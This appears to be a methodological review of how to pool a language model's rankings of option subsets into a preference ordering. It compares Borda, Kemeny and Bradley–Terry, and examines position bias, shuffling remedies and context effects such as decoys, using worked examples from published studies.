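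*Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error* reports that Copeland's method had a smaller error than the Kemeny rule on both synthetic and real data. The synthetic test by de Weerdt and colleagues had six candidates and between 5 and 50 voters, and each candidate was missing from a vote with probability 0.7. About 42% of such votes contain fewer than two candidates, so they provide no comparisons, and even with 50 voters, each pair appears together only 4.5 times on average. The result therefore suggests caution about Kemeny when there is very little data. It is unclear how many elections they simulated for each setting. The human data came from a task about dots on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and covered only four candidates, so neither test is much evidence about a pool of 20.

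*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2023) compares three ways to turn Borda scores into an ordering. The first sorts the options by score. The second repeatedly removes the winner, places it next from the top and recalculates the scores. The third repeatedly removes the loser instead and fills the ordering from the bottom. In the opening example, removing winners gives B-A-C. Removing losers gives A-B-C, because C is removed first and A then beats B. A researcher can use either removal method with subset rankings, because recalculating Borda scores requires only the win rates among the remaining options.

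Boehmer and colleagues simulated 10,000 elections, each with ten candidates and 100 voters. They drew the voters' rankings from the Mallows model, with noise levels from none to completely random. They found evidence that removing winners was the best of the three methods for recovering the true ranking. Their study covers several ways of awarding points and uses full rankings, so it is only weak evidence about which method to use with Borda scores computed from subsets.

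Borda points seem hard to improve on when answers follow a utility model. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (2016) compares the percentage of pairwise constraints satisfied by Borda points with the percentage satisfied by the best possible points for each position. On simulated Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce data, Borda came within 1.2 percentage points of the best possible result when all constraints had equal weight. On two real data sets, Borda satisfied 94.67% and 91.92% of the constraints, while the best possible points satisfied 95.98% and 92.93%.

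Shah and Wainwright compared win counts with Spectral MLE, a method that fits the Bradley–Terry model, on simulated pools of 500 options. Both methods found the top 125 perfectly when the data followed Bradley–Terry or Thurstone. When a single option broke the pattern, or two groups held opposite preferences, counting still succeeded but Spectral MLE often failed. However, Shah and Wainwright defined the top options as those with the highest average win rates, which is what counting estimates. They therefore judged a fitted model against Borda's target, just as Ali and Meila judged Borda against Kemeny's target.

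Shah and Wainwright's experiments with people are fairer, because the questions had correct answers. Mechanical Turk workers compared distances between cities, the pitch of piano notes and the number of spelling mistakes in texts. Each task had 8 to 16 items, and 17% to 40% of the comparisons were wrong. Counting identified the top quarter of items more accurately than Spectral MLE in all three tasks. But a standard maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order as counting when all pairs are compared equally often, so these results don't show that every Bradley–Terry fit is worse than counting.

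Hosseini and colleagues' experiment with countries, films and paintings is the closest to subset ranking. They recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk and collected 16 responses to each question. Their baseline rules, which used only the participants' votes, were Borda, Copeland, Maximin (which sorts options by their worst contest) and Schulze (which compares chains of wins). They didn't include Kemeny.

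Their own method also uses participants' predictions of how others would answer, and favours answers that were more common than predicted. This can help when a knowledgeable minority expects to be outvoted. One version, which corrected each subset before pooling, recovered the true rankings significantly better than the baselines. Another, which pooled first, matched Schulze and beat the other baselines. These gains come from the predictions, so they aren't evidence for any rule that uses votes alone. The method doesn't transfer naturally to one language model's preferences, because there is no crowd to predict and no known true ranking.

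None of these experiments used a language model's preferences. The simulations also generate errors independently, whereas a language model may make the same mistake every time. All three approaches would reproduce that mistake, so agreement between them wouldn't reveal it.

### Which rule to use

Borda is the safest starting point when there are few answers, because each option's score uses its placements against all the other options, while the majority on a single pair may be based on only about ten answers. Fitted Bradley–Terry scores will usually give much the same order, although the researcher has to cap the score of an option that never loses.

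When two options are close, which measure to use depends on what the researcher means by "preferred". The direct win rate measures how often the model places A above B when it sees both, but 6 wins out of 10 is too little evidence to conclude that it prefers A in this sense. The difference between their Borda scores is more informative about which option generally ranks higher in the pool.

The main reason to use Kemeny is to handle majority cycles, which *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation* says it is designed to do. However, which majority Kemeny reverses may depend on a few answers. Borda and fitted scores also give an ordering when there is a cycle, but they don't show that the cycle exists. Researchers should therefore report the cycle and its win rates alongside the ordering, whichever rule they use.

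A Kemeny ordering has no scores, so it doesn't show how strongly the language model prefers one option to another. Borda scores are easy to interpret as average win rates, but adding or removing options changes them. The difference between two options' Bradley–Terry scores gives a win rate for that pair, even if the two never appeared together, provided the Bradley–Terry model fits. We can check the fit by comparing predicted and actual win rates, ideally in answers we didn't use to fit the scores.

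All three calculations use the same answers, so running them together adds almost no work. If they disagree about A and B, the researcher should collect more answers containing both, and then compare win rates that give every pair equal weight. If A still beats B head to head but B has the higher average win rate, the researcher should report both results, because a single ordering can show only one of them.

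## Does the order in which options are listed change the result, and does shuffling cure it?

All of the pooling rules start from win rates, so any bias in the win rates carries over into the preference ordering. The order in which the prompt lists the options is a common source of bias. Shuffling the list keeps list position from favouring any one option, but it also moves win rates towards 50%. If it moves some win rates further than others, the Borda ordering can change.

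The result can depend on an option's position in the list, its label, and whether the model has to name the best or the worst option first. Most studies don't separate position from label, because the first option is nearly always also option A or number 1. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) did separate them. It had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 choose among 24 city projects, with 180 simulated voters per model, then reversed either the list or only the projects' ID numbers. Reversing the list changed LLaMA-2's pooled result so much that its Kendall tau correlation with the original was −0.2 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse). LLaMA-2 was more stable when only the numbers changed. GPT-4 Turbo was more stable than LLaMA-2 when the list was reversed, but some of its lowest-ranked projects rose when the numbers changed. Neither model simply favoured the top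 of the list.

Both models are long out of date, but the distinction between an option's position and its label still matters. Shuffling the list doesn't remove any effect of the labels if every option keeps its own number, so the researcher has to randomise both, as Chawla and colleagues did.

No published study appears to test whether a language model's preferences change when it has to list the worst option first. The nearest example is ListT5, a ranking system that *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes as listing passages from least to most relevant. In theory, the direction need not matter. Rankings in the Plackett–Luce example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 can also be filled from the bottom, choosing the worst option each time with probability proportional to 1 divided by its strength. A then comes first in 61% of rankings instead of 57%,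 but every win rate stays the same, so Borda and Kemeny give the same result. A real model's win rates may change, however. To test this, the researcher can ask for the worst first in half of the prompts and compare the win rates, after checking that the model followed the instruction.

### How strong is position bias?

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, asked three small models to rank 25 films or books by how well they suited a particular user, and presented each list in 20 random orders. They computed the rankings from the models' token probabilities, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking and only the listing order could change it. The average correlation between two rankings of the same list was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model and dataset, so two rankings disagreed on 15% to 21% of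 pairs on average.

*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) also reshuffles the list and treats a low average correlation as a sign of position bias. When the model samples its replies at random, as in most preference studies, some of the disagreement would occur even if the list stayed the same. A fair test needs to compare the shuffled rankings with a second set from identical prompts.

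The favoured positions differ between studies. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Bito and colleagues tested, put later-listed films in its top five more often than early ones. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, trained the same model to rank films and found that it favoured positions a little way into the list over the first and last ones. When they moved one film through all 25 positions and kept the others fixed, its average rank was 3.09 places better in the best position than in the worst. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, rankings got worse when the relevant passage wasn't at the beginning. Researchers therefore have to measure the bias for their own model and prompt.

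Zhang and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Much larger models are less sensitive to position on questions with right answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to each multiple-choice question in each of the four positions, changing its label to match. Accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B but by only 3.6 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 8.1 points when it answered directly and by 1.5 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

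This is only weak evidence about close preferences. If a model knows the answers to nine questions in ten, the options' positions can decide only the tenth, so its accuracy can't vary much. When a model likes two jokes about equally, there is no right answer to outweigh the effect of position.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between numbers, baby names or fictional city names, using 200 pairs of each, both orders and 50 wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed baby name 82% of the time but the first-listed number only 63% of the time. GPT-5 Mini had almost no position bias with baby names (51%) but chose the first-listed city only 39% of the time. So a model's position bias in one pool doesn't reliably predict its bias in another.

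### What shuffling does to the win rates

Suppose that the model follows the listed order of A and B with probability q, and otherwise places A above B with probability p. In shuffled lists, A comes before B half of the time, so the measured win rate is

$$\frac{q}{2} + (1-q)\,p$$

The distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − q, so a win rate above 50% stays above 50% unless q is 1. In an example from *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content (q = 0.8) and otherwise prefers text written by a language model 90% of the time. Its measured preference for that text is only 58%.

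With q = 0.5, a 60–40 preference becomes 55–45. The gap is half as wide, so near-even pairs need about four times as much data. In the running example of 20 options in subsets of five, we would need about 780 observations of the pair instead of 194 to have a four-in-five chance of showing that A is ahead. Collecting them would take nearly 15,000 rankings instead of 3,700.

Under this model, the first-listed option wins (1 + q)/2 of comparisons when both orders are equally common, so we can estimate q from Blumer and colleagues' results. For a language model that favours the second option, q is the probability of following the list in reverse.

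| Model and choices | First-listed option wins | q | A 60–40 preference becomes | Data needed for near-even pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, baby names | 51% | 0.02 | 59.8–40.2 | 1.04 times |
| GPT-5 Mini, cities | 39% | 0.22 (reverse) | 57.8–42.2 | 1.6 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, numbers | 63% | 0.26 | 57.4–42.6 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, baby names | 82% | 0.64 | 53.6–46.4 | 7.7 times |

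These figures come from pairwise choices. The formula also holds for each pair in a longer list, but q may be different there.

If q is 1, the answers contain no information about the preference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) found this in an experiment that posed 18 dilemmas to nine models, 40 times each, with the labels swapped in half of the prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter under both labellings on all 18 dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11. A model with no preference would do this on about six by chance. If a model always gives the same letter, averaging over the two labellings produces a 50–50 split, which looks the same as a balanced preference. *Utility Engineering* averages over both orders in the same way, so its utility fit treats a pair as a tie if the model always answers "A".

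The pair may really be a tie, since a model with no preference might always pick the same letter. But when Won and colleagues let DeepSeek reason first, the share of dilemmas where it stuck to one letter fell from 100% to 22%, and the average distance of its choices from an even split rose from 6% to 63% of the maximum. Reasoning could create a preference as well as reveal one, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the result with reasoning is the true one. The dilemmas were also in Korean, and position bias can be larger outside English. When Li and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to think step by step, its accuracy varied by 20.8 points in Chinese and 3.6 in English.

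For any pair with a win rate near 50%, the researcher should report A's win rate separately for answers that listed A first and answers that listed B first. If A wins about half the time in both orders, the preference is balanced. If A nearly always wins in one order and hardly ever wins in the other, position or label determines the answer.

Won and colleagues' results also show that q can differ between questions for the same model, since Opus gave a fixed letter on some dilemmas but not on others. If q were the same for every pair, all Borda scores would move towards 1/2 by the same factor and keep their order, but when q differs, the order can change. In the earlier example, A beats B and C in 60% of answers and B always beats C, so Borda puts B first with 0.7 to A's 0.6. If the model follows the listed order with probability 0.8 only when comparing B and C, B's measured win rate over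 C drops from 100% to 60%. B's score then falls to 0.5 and A moves into first place, as it would for any q above 0.4 on that pair.

The Kemeny ordering is A-B-C in both cases, because a smaller majority is still a majority. With enough data, uneven values of q below 1 can't change the Kemeny ordering if the majorities form no cycle. In a cycle, the sizes of the margins matter. The earlier cycle had win-rate margins of 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. If q were above 0.5 for B and C and zero for the other two pairs, the margin between B and C would become the smallest, and the result would change from B-C-A to C-A-B. With only about ten answers per pair, a shrunken majority is also more likely to be reversed by chance, which affects both rules.

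### Permutation self-consistency

*Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a ranking method called permutation self-consistency. The method keeps the instruction fixed, shuffles the list at random 20 times, has the model rank the whole list each time and returns the Kemeny ordering of the 20 rankings. Tang and colleagues set the temperature to zero because random sampling didn't improve the results. The rankings therefore differ mainly because of the shuffles.

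The method was tested on 100 lists of ten arithmetic expressions, 100 lists of ten words, and 100 maths problems with their sentences scrambled. The table gives Kendall tau correlations with the correct order, multiplied by 100, for a typical single ranking and for the pooled ranking.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.5 → 89.6 | 64.0 → 75.2 | 34.7 → 52.9 |
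| Words | 89.9 → 92.0 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 55.3 → 74.2 |
| Sentences | 88.4 → 90.5 | 82.1 → 88.4 | 46.7 → 65.3 |

Pooling also helped when the models ranked passages by relevance to a search query. When GPT-4 ranked 20 passages in one prompt, pooling raised its nDCG@10 from 60.88 to 64.88 on one set of queries and from 57.78 to 62.49 on another. RankVicuna, whose training included shuffled lists, gained little and sometimes did worse. On average, pooling five rankings gave 67% of the improvement from pooling 20. These are 2023 models, and newer ones with less position bias may gain less.

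The choice of pooling rule mattered much less than pooling itself. GPT-3.5 scored 64.0 on arithmetic with a single ranking, 74.6 when Tang and colleagues pooled the 20 rankings with Borda, and 75.2 with Kemeny. Pooling also removed most of the dependence on the starting order. When the models ranked 20 passages in one prompt, reversing the search engine's order lowered GPT-3.5's score by about five points and raised GPT-4's by two to three. After pooling, the scores from the two starting orders were within 1.4 points of each other.

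Tang and colleagues prove two propositions about when the method recovers a true ranking. In the first, each answer puts a randomly chosen group of items in the right relative order and scrambles the rest at random. (The group must have at least two items, since one item has no relative order.) Every pair is then more likely to come out right than wrong. If the chance of an error is at most 1/2 − δ for every pair, the probability that m rankings of n items give any pair a wrong majority is at most

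$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\, e^{-2m\delta^2}$$

This goes to zero as m grows, so the Kemeny ordering converges to the true one. The second proposition covers mistakes that depend on the input order, such as losing track of items in the middle. If the model always gets some items right and scrambles the others, shuffling spreads the mistakes over random items, and the first proposition applies.

The number of rankings needed depends heavily on δ. For ten items and a model that gets each pair right 80% of the time, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of the correct order after 38 rankings. If each ranking gets only one random pair right and orders the rest at random, the same guarantee takes about 27,500 rankings.

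In practice, a model's errors depend partly on where the items stand in the list. Tang and colleagues counted how often models reversed two passages at different positions in the input. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle of the list more often than those near the ends, while GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than those near the start. Shuffling can correct for this because every passage sometimes lands in the error-prone positions, but it can't correct mistakes that the model makes about particular items regardless of position.

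The sorting scores suggest that such mistakes are common. GPT-3.5 scored 64.0 on arithmetic, which means that a single ranking puts about 82% of pairs in the right order. If each shuffle independently had an 82% chance of ordering any given pair correctly, the majority of 20 rankings would be right on more than 99.9% of pairs. The pooled ranking scored 75.2, which corresponds to only 87.6% of pairs, so roughly two-thirds of the mistakes remained, and more shuffles would probably not remove them.

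With preferences, a tendency that persists in every listing order is what the researcher wants to measure, not an error, so shuffling only has to cancel out the effect of position. But the propositions can't show that it does, because they are about convergence to a true ranking, which preferences don't have.

A few shuffles are not enough to remove the effect of position. When Bito and colleagues used Borda to pool the rankings from three shuffles, then repeated this with new shuffles, the correlation between the pooled rankings was 0.72 to 0.80, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 for single rankings. A method that takes the top item, removes it, reshuffles the rest and asks again reached 0.76 to 0.83, but needed 25 calls per list. A third method estimates how position affects the ranking and corrects for it. In the setting where Bito and colleagues checked it for position bias, items in every position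 had a similar chance of ranking in the top five, but the correlations between its rankings were below 0.13, so a lack of average position bias doesn't show that the rankings are stable.

### Shuffling only within groups

Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Training with Memory*, report that partial shuffling can give more consistent results than shuffling the whole list. Their task is to turn a question into an SQL database query. One model writes eight candidate queries, and another ranks them to choose the best. Before the ranking, the researchers run all eight queries, group those that return the same result and put the largest group first. They then shuffle the queries only within each group. They measure consistency by starting from two different orders of the same eight candidates and checking whether the model chooses the same query both times.

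| Method | Same candidate chosen both times |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.58% |
| One ranking, no shuffling | 18.98% |
| Pooled, whole list shuffled | 23.04% |
| Pooled, shuffled within groups | 29.04% |

Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in position bias, but it could arise even if the bias were unchanged. Sorting by group size turns different starting orders into similar prompts, so the model's bias favours the same candidates each time. For example, a model that always picks the first item would be perfectly consistent if the researcher always listed the items alphabetically.

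The fixed order is reasonable for SQL queries because a result that many candidates agree on is more likely to be correct. The share of cases in which the model chose the same candidate twice and was right also rose, from 14.18% to 19.18%. Preferences have no comparable prior, so the whole subset needs shuffling. If a researcher sorted jokes by their provisional scores and shuffled only those with similar scores, any position bias would favour the same jokes in every prompt and partly confirm the first results.

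### Choosing a remedy

The researcher can measure position bias from the answers already collected, without extra calls to the model. If listing order has no effect, the model should rank the earlier-listed option higher in about half of all pairs. In 200 shuffled rankings of five options, this share has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a figure outside 47% to 53% suggests a bias. A preference for the middle of the list wouldn't show up in this test. To detect one, the researcher can also average the Borda scores of the options listed first, then of those listed second, and so on. Without bias, each of the five averages should usually fall between 0.45 and 0.55.

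Random shuffling alone is good enough if q is around 0.1 or less, since near-even pairs then need at most about a quarter more data than they would without bias. If the bias is stronger, it helps to show each list forwards and backwards. This puts A before B in exactly half the lists, while purely random orders might do so in seven of ten, which adds noise to the win rate. At q = 0.5, showing lists both ways reduces the data needed for near-even pairs from four times the unbiased amount to three times. At q = 0.64, the estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 and baby names, the reduction is from 7.7 times to 4.6 times.

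Mirroring uses two calls per subset, so 200 calls cover only 100 different subsets, which on average leaves about one of the 190 pairs unseen. It also cancels only an advantage that rises or falls steadily from the first place to the last. An advantage for the middle remains, because the third option in a list of five is third in both directions. Drawing a new random order for each subset before mirroring it lets that advantage average out across subsets.

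The researcher can also estimate the bias and remove it. Blumer and colleagues include a term for "presented first" in a logistic regression, which assumes that being first multiplies an option's odds of winning by the same factor in every pair. If the first-listed option wins 82% of evenly matched comparisons, that factor is about 4.6. An option that would win 60% of the time without the bias would then win 87% of the time when listed first and 25% when listed second. Shuffling alone would average these to 56%, while the fitted model would recover the 60%. For subset rankings, the researcher could add a separate term for each list position to the Plackett–Luce model.

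This works only if the assumption about the odds is roughly right. Under that assumption, a 90–10 preference averages 82–18 after shuffling, whereas the listed-order model with q = 0.64 gives 64–36. Comparing pairs with strong and weak preferences can show which model fits better. Neither can recover a preference when the language model always answers with the same letter. It is therefore safer to shuffle anyway and use the fitted term to check the shuffled win rates.

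Letting the model reason before it ranks may reduce the bias itself, as it did in studies by Li and colleagues and by Won and colleagues. However, it makes replies longer, and the ordering then describes what the model prefers after reasoning, which may differ from what it prefers when it answers at once. If the answers are meant to represent the model's behaviour in ordinary use, the researcher should choose the reasoning setting that matches that use and collect the extra data that any remaining bias requires.

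## What if a ranking depends on which other options are shown?

Shuffling changes the order of the options in the list, but not which options are in it. A model may still rank A above B whenever the third option is C, and B above A whenever it is D, regardless of the listing order. This is called a context effect. The absence of context effects is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but the same name is also used for a separate condition on pooling rules.

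### Two conditions with the same name

Arrow's condition applies to the pooling rule and requires the pooled order of A and B to depend only on how each answer orders A and B. Borda violates this condition. In the earlier example with 60% A-B-C and 40% B-C-A, Borda puts B first, with a score of 0.7 against 0.6 for A. If the B-C-A answers become B-A-C, no answer changes its order of A and B, but A's score rises to 0.8 while B's stays at 0.7, so A comes first.

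Bradley–Terry scores usually follow the Borda order, and they behave the same way. This probably explains a result in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which trained a policy on simulated preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method usually fits Bradley–Terry scores. When the options were B and R, the policy almost never chose R. After a third option was added to the data, it chose R nearly always. A voting rule that picks any option preferred to every other in head-to-head comparisons chose B both times.

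The second condition, which comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, is about the chooser. It requires the odds between two options to be the same in every set that contains both. With $P(x \mid S)$ for the probability of choosing x from the set S, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it as

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}$$

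for any two sets S and T that include x and y. The version that matters for subset rankings replaces the odds of being chosen with the win rate: the model must place x above y equally often whatever else is in the subset. This follows from the assumption behind subset Borda scoring, that each answer is a full ranking from which the missing options have dropped out.

Borda's failure of Arrow's condition does little harm here. A Borda score measures how an option does against the pool, so it should change when the pool does. To leave C out, a researcher can delete its row and column from the table of win rates and recalculate. But if the model breaks the second condition, the remaining win rates partly depend on C's presence, and the researcher would need to collect new answers without C to learn what they would be.

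A model can also break Luce's condition without breaking the version for win rates. Economists use an example with a car, a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose that half of a model's answers rank the car above both buses and half rank it below both, and that in either case each bus is equally likely to rank above the other. When the list has only the car and the red bus, each comes first half of the time. With all three, the car still comes first in half of the answers, but the red bus comes first in only a quarter, so the ratio of the car's first places to the red bus's rises from 1:1 to 2:1. The car's win rate over the red bus is 50% with either list. Most experiments on context effects record only first choices, and some of the changes they find would not appear in win rates.

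One kind of change can't disappear in this way. If every answer is a full ranking restricted to the options shown, an option that comes first in a large set also comes first in any subset that contains it. Adding an option can therefore never make an existing one more likely to be ranked first, a property called regularity. A violation of regularity is clear evidence that the model's ordering depends on the context.

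### Attraction, compromise and similarity

The best-known violation is the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy makes one of the original options, the target, more likely to be chosen. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between candidates for six jobs. In their example for a nurse, the target has three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other candidate has six and three. They then added a decoy with two and five. The target is better than the decoy on both counts, while the other candidate is better on only one.

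The compromise effect favours an option that lies between two extremes. A third candidate with one year of decision-making and eight of patient care would make the target the balanced choice. In the similarity effect, a new option takes first places mainly from the options it resembles, as the blue bus did. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) points out that each of the three effects can reverse the order of the two original options.

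The direction of a decoy's effect isn't always predictable. In a repulsion effect, the decoy lowers the target's share. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) gives the example of a buyer choosing among one white shirt and two blue ones. The buyer may treat the blue shirts as a single category and hold the flaws of one against the other.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that an attraction effect can arise without any change in what matters to the chooser, if it ranks the options on each attribute and adds up the ranks. This amounts to a small Borda count inside each decision. With only two nurses, each is first on one attribute, so they tie. With the decoy, the target is first on patient care and second on decision-making, for 2 + 1 = 3 points. Its rival is first on decision-making but last on patient care, for 2 points.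 This method produces no compromise effect, because adding a decoy with one year on one attribute and eight on the other would leave all three candidates with 2 points. It is unknown whether language models do anything like this, but the example shows how a failure of Arrow's condition within each decision becomes a failure of Luce's condition in the choices.

Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over the presentation orders, with 100 answers per order from GPT-4. The decoy raised the target's share for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. A detailed warning about the effect didn't reliably reduce it. A decoy that was worse than both candidates on everything made little difference. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect. The prompt described the two qualifications as equally important and gave the candidates mirror-image records. This made the choice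 close by design, and context effects can change the result most easily when the choice is close.

### An early test with rankings

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested full rankings instead of first choices. They took the first 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, for 1,140 in total. Five models ranked the four answers to each question at temperature zero, with five worked examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues then removed one answer, asked for a ranking of the other three, and compared it with the original ranking without that answer. The two rankings would match if removing the answer didn't change the order of the others.

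They also asked for the four answers ranked from least to most preferred, reversed the result and compared it with the usual most-to-least ranking. This is close to the worst-first test described earlier, but the questions here are factual.

| Model | Similarity after removing the correct answer | Similarity after removing a random wrong answer | Same favourite in ascending and descending rankings | Same full ranking |
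|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 49.7 | 66.3 | 73.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 55.5 | 75.2 | 70.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 57.9 | 74.6 | 70.7% | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.5 | 69.7 | 61.4% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 81.3 | 85.4% | 44.6% |

For every model, the ascending and descending requests gave different rankings more than half the time. The rankings still matched in full more often than the roughly 4% expected for two unrelated rankings of four answers, so they are clearly related.

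The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues define similarity as 1 − MED/2n, where MED is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one ranking into the other and n is the number of options. With three options, two random orderings would score at least 67 on average, yet all five models score below that once the correct answer is removed. Either the printed formula leaves something out or the scores also reflect another change, such as new labels for the remaining answers. The absolute scores are therefore not informative, though the drop between the first two columns may be.

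The drop is unsurprising because a model that can identify the correct answer has a reason to rank it first but often has no reason to order the three wrong ones, so removing the correct answer leaves only near-ties. Preferences have no correct answer to remove, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that questions with correct answers are an imperfect stand-in for preferences.

Removing an answer also moves the answers listed after it up one place. This shift alone could have altered many rankings, because in a separate test with pairs of answers, the models made the same choice in both listing orders only 67% (GPT-4o) to 83% (Qwen-1.5-110B) of the time. A cleaner design would replace one of the answers not being compared, put the new answer in the same position, and repeat the comparison in every listing order.

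### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports that several GPT models showed similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects, though not always with the same decoys as in people. In the traffic simulations of *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), a language model played the travellers. When a new road was added, travellers shifted towards a road that was better than the new one, although almost none took the new road itself. A model's training data may include textbook examples of decoys, so it helps to test with material the model hasn't seen, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) does with new product descriptions.

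The broadest test is by Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk, and measured how far the odds between the original two moved after correcting for position. Their index is

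$$\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

where D is the change in the log-odds. An index of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means that the odds changed threefold. Averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, with 0.503 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 0.301 for GPT-4o.

These figures exaggerate the practical effect for some models. A threefold change in the odds takes a 50% preference to 75%, but it takes a 99% preference only to 97%. Gemma 4's log-odds responded most strongly to return and risk, and Llama 3.1 8B's responded least, so part of the difference between their indices may reflect the scale of their log-odds. Sampling noise would also lower the index where Buchanan and Foster had to estimate probabilities from sampled choices. They conclude that the models' orderings are fairly stable, but that the strength of preference varies, which affects choices only near indifference. Changes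 in preference strength therefore affect Borda scores more than they affect a Kemeny ordering when the pairwise preferences have no cycles.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, separated context effects from noise. They studied Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each option, on tasks such as deciding what a bank customer is asking about. They measured the log-odds between the correct label and its closest rival before and after adding a third label. Every kind of added label shifted the log-odds by more than noise could explain, typically by 0.20 to 0.52, which would move an even split to between 55–45 and 63–37. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability had an effect.

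For comparison, Rajput and colleagues listed all the options in a prompt to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small language model, and read off its probabilities. Adding one option typically shifted the log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1, enough to turn an even split into 67–33 or 75–25. Adding a label similar to the rival shifted the log-odds towards the correct answer by only 0.18 on average, so most of the movement had no consistent direction. Even with two options, the model was barely better than guessing on these items, so it is a poor guide to stronger models. All the tasks have correct answers.

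Together, these experiments make it likely that the other options shown affect some close preferences. But none of them pools rankings of random subsets, so they don't show how often this would change a pooled ordering.

### The ordering belongs to a pool

Take a pool of four options, W, X, Y and Z, and subsets of three. X and Y appear together only beside Z or beside W. Suppose that the model places X above Y in 80% of answers beside Z and in 30% beside W, and that both always beat Z and W. If the two subsets appear equally often, the win rate of X over Y is

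$$\frac{0.80 + 0.30}{2} = 0.55$$

and both Borda and Kemeny put X first. Drop Z from the pool, and the only subset left is the one with W, in which Y wins 70% of the time. Y now comes first, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

The order depends on the sampling scheme as much as on the pool. If Z is the third option in a share f of the answers, X's win rate over Y is 0.30 + 0.50f, so X leads only if f is above 0.4. A researcher could reverse the order without noticing by collecting extra answers that happened to include W more often, or by changing the subset size. Subsets of two show X and Y alone, and subsets of four show them with both Z and W. X's win rate in either case can't be calculated from the 80% and the 30%. In the study by Rajput and colleagues, the typical shift from the two-option log-odds grew from 0.26 with four options to 0.42 with 16 when the added labels came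 mostly from the same task.

If the model's ranking of X and Y depends on which other options are shown, there is no single ordering of the two. The pooled ordering describes the model's average behaviour for one pool, one subset size and one way of drawing subsets, so a report of the ordering has to state all three. That average may still be what the researcher wants, and drawing subsets at random estimates it without bias.

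In a larger pool, each option has less effect on how the others compare because it appears alongside them less often. With 20 options shown in subsets of five, X and Y can appear with 816 different sets of three other options, and Z is in one-sixth of them. If Z's presence raises X's win rate over Y from 50% to 80%, X's overall win rate is 55%, and dropping Z lowers it by only five points. Many similar options are a bigger problem. Ten jokes about the same politician may change how the model ranks all the other options, and a Borda score also counts a win over near-duplicates once for each copy. Removing near-duplicates before collecting any answers avoids both problems.

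Another way to avoid this dependence is to ask about each option separately. When Rajput and colleagues replaced the list with one yes-or-no question per option, the effect of added options almost vanished, but the system picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Rating preferences separately also has a drawback, the disagreement that Kim and colleagues found.

### Testing whether companions matter

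The simplest test is to check whether one option's win rate against another changes with the third option shown by more than chance would explain. In the example, the researcher could collect 30 answers with Z as the third option and 30 with W, five in each of the six listing orders. Suppose that X wins 24 of the first 30 and 9 of the second. If the true win rate were 55% in both cases, the difference between the measured rates would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The observed difference is 50 points, and one that large would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 studies.

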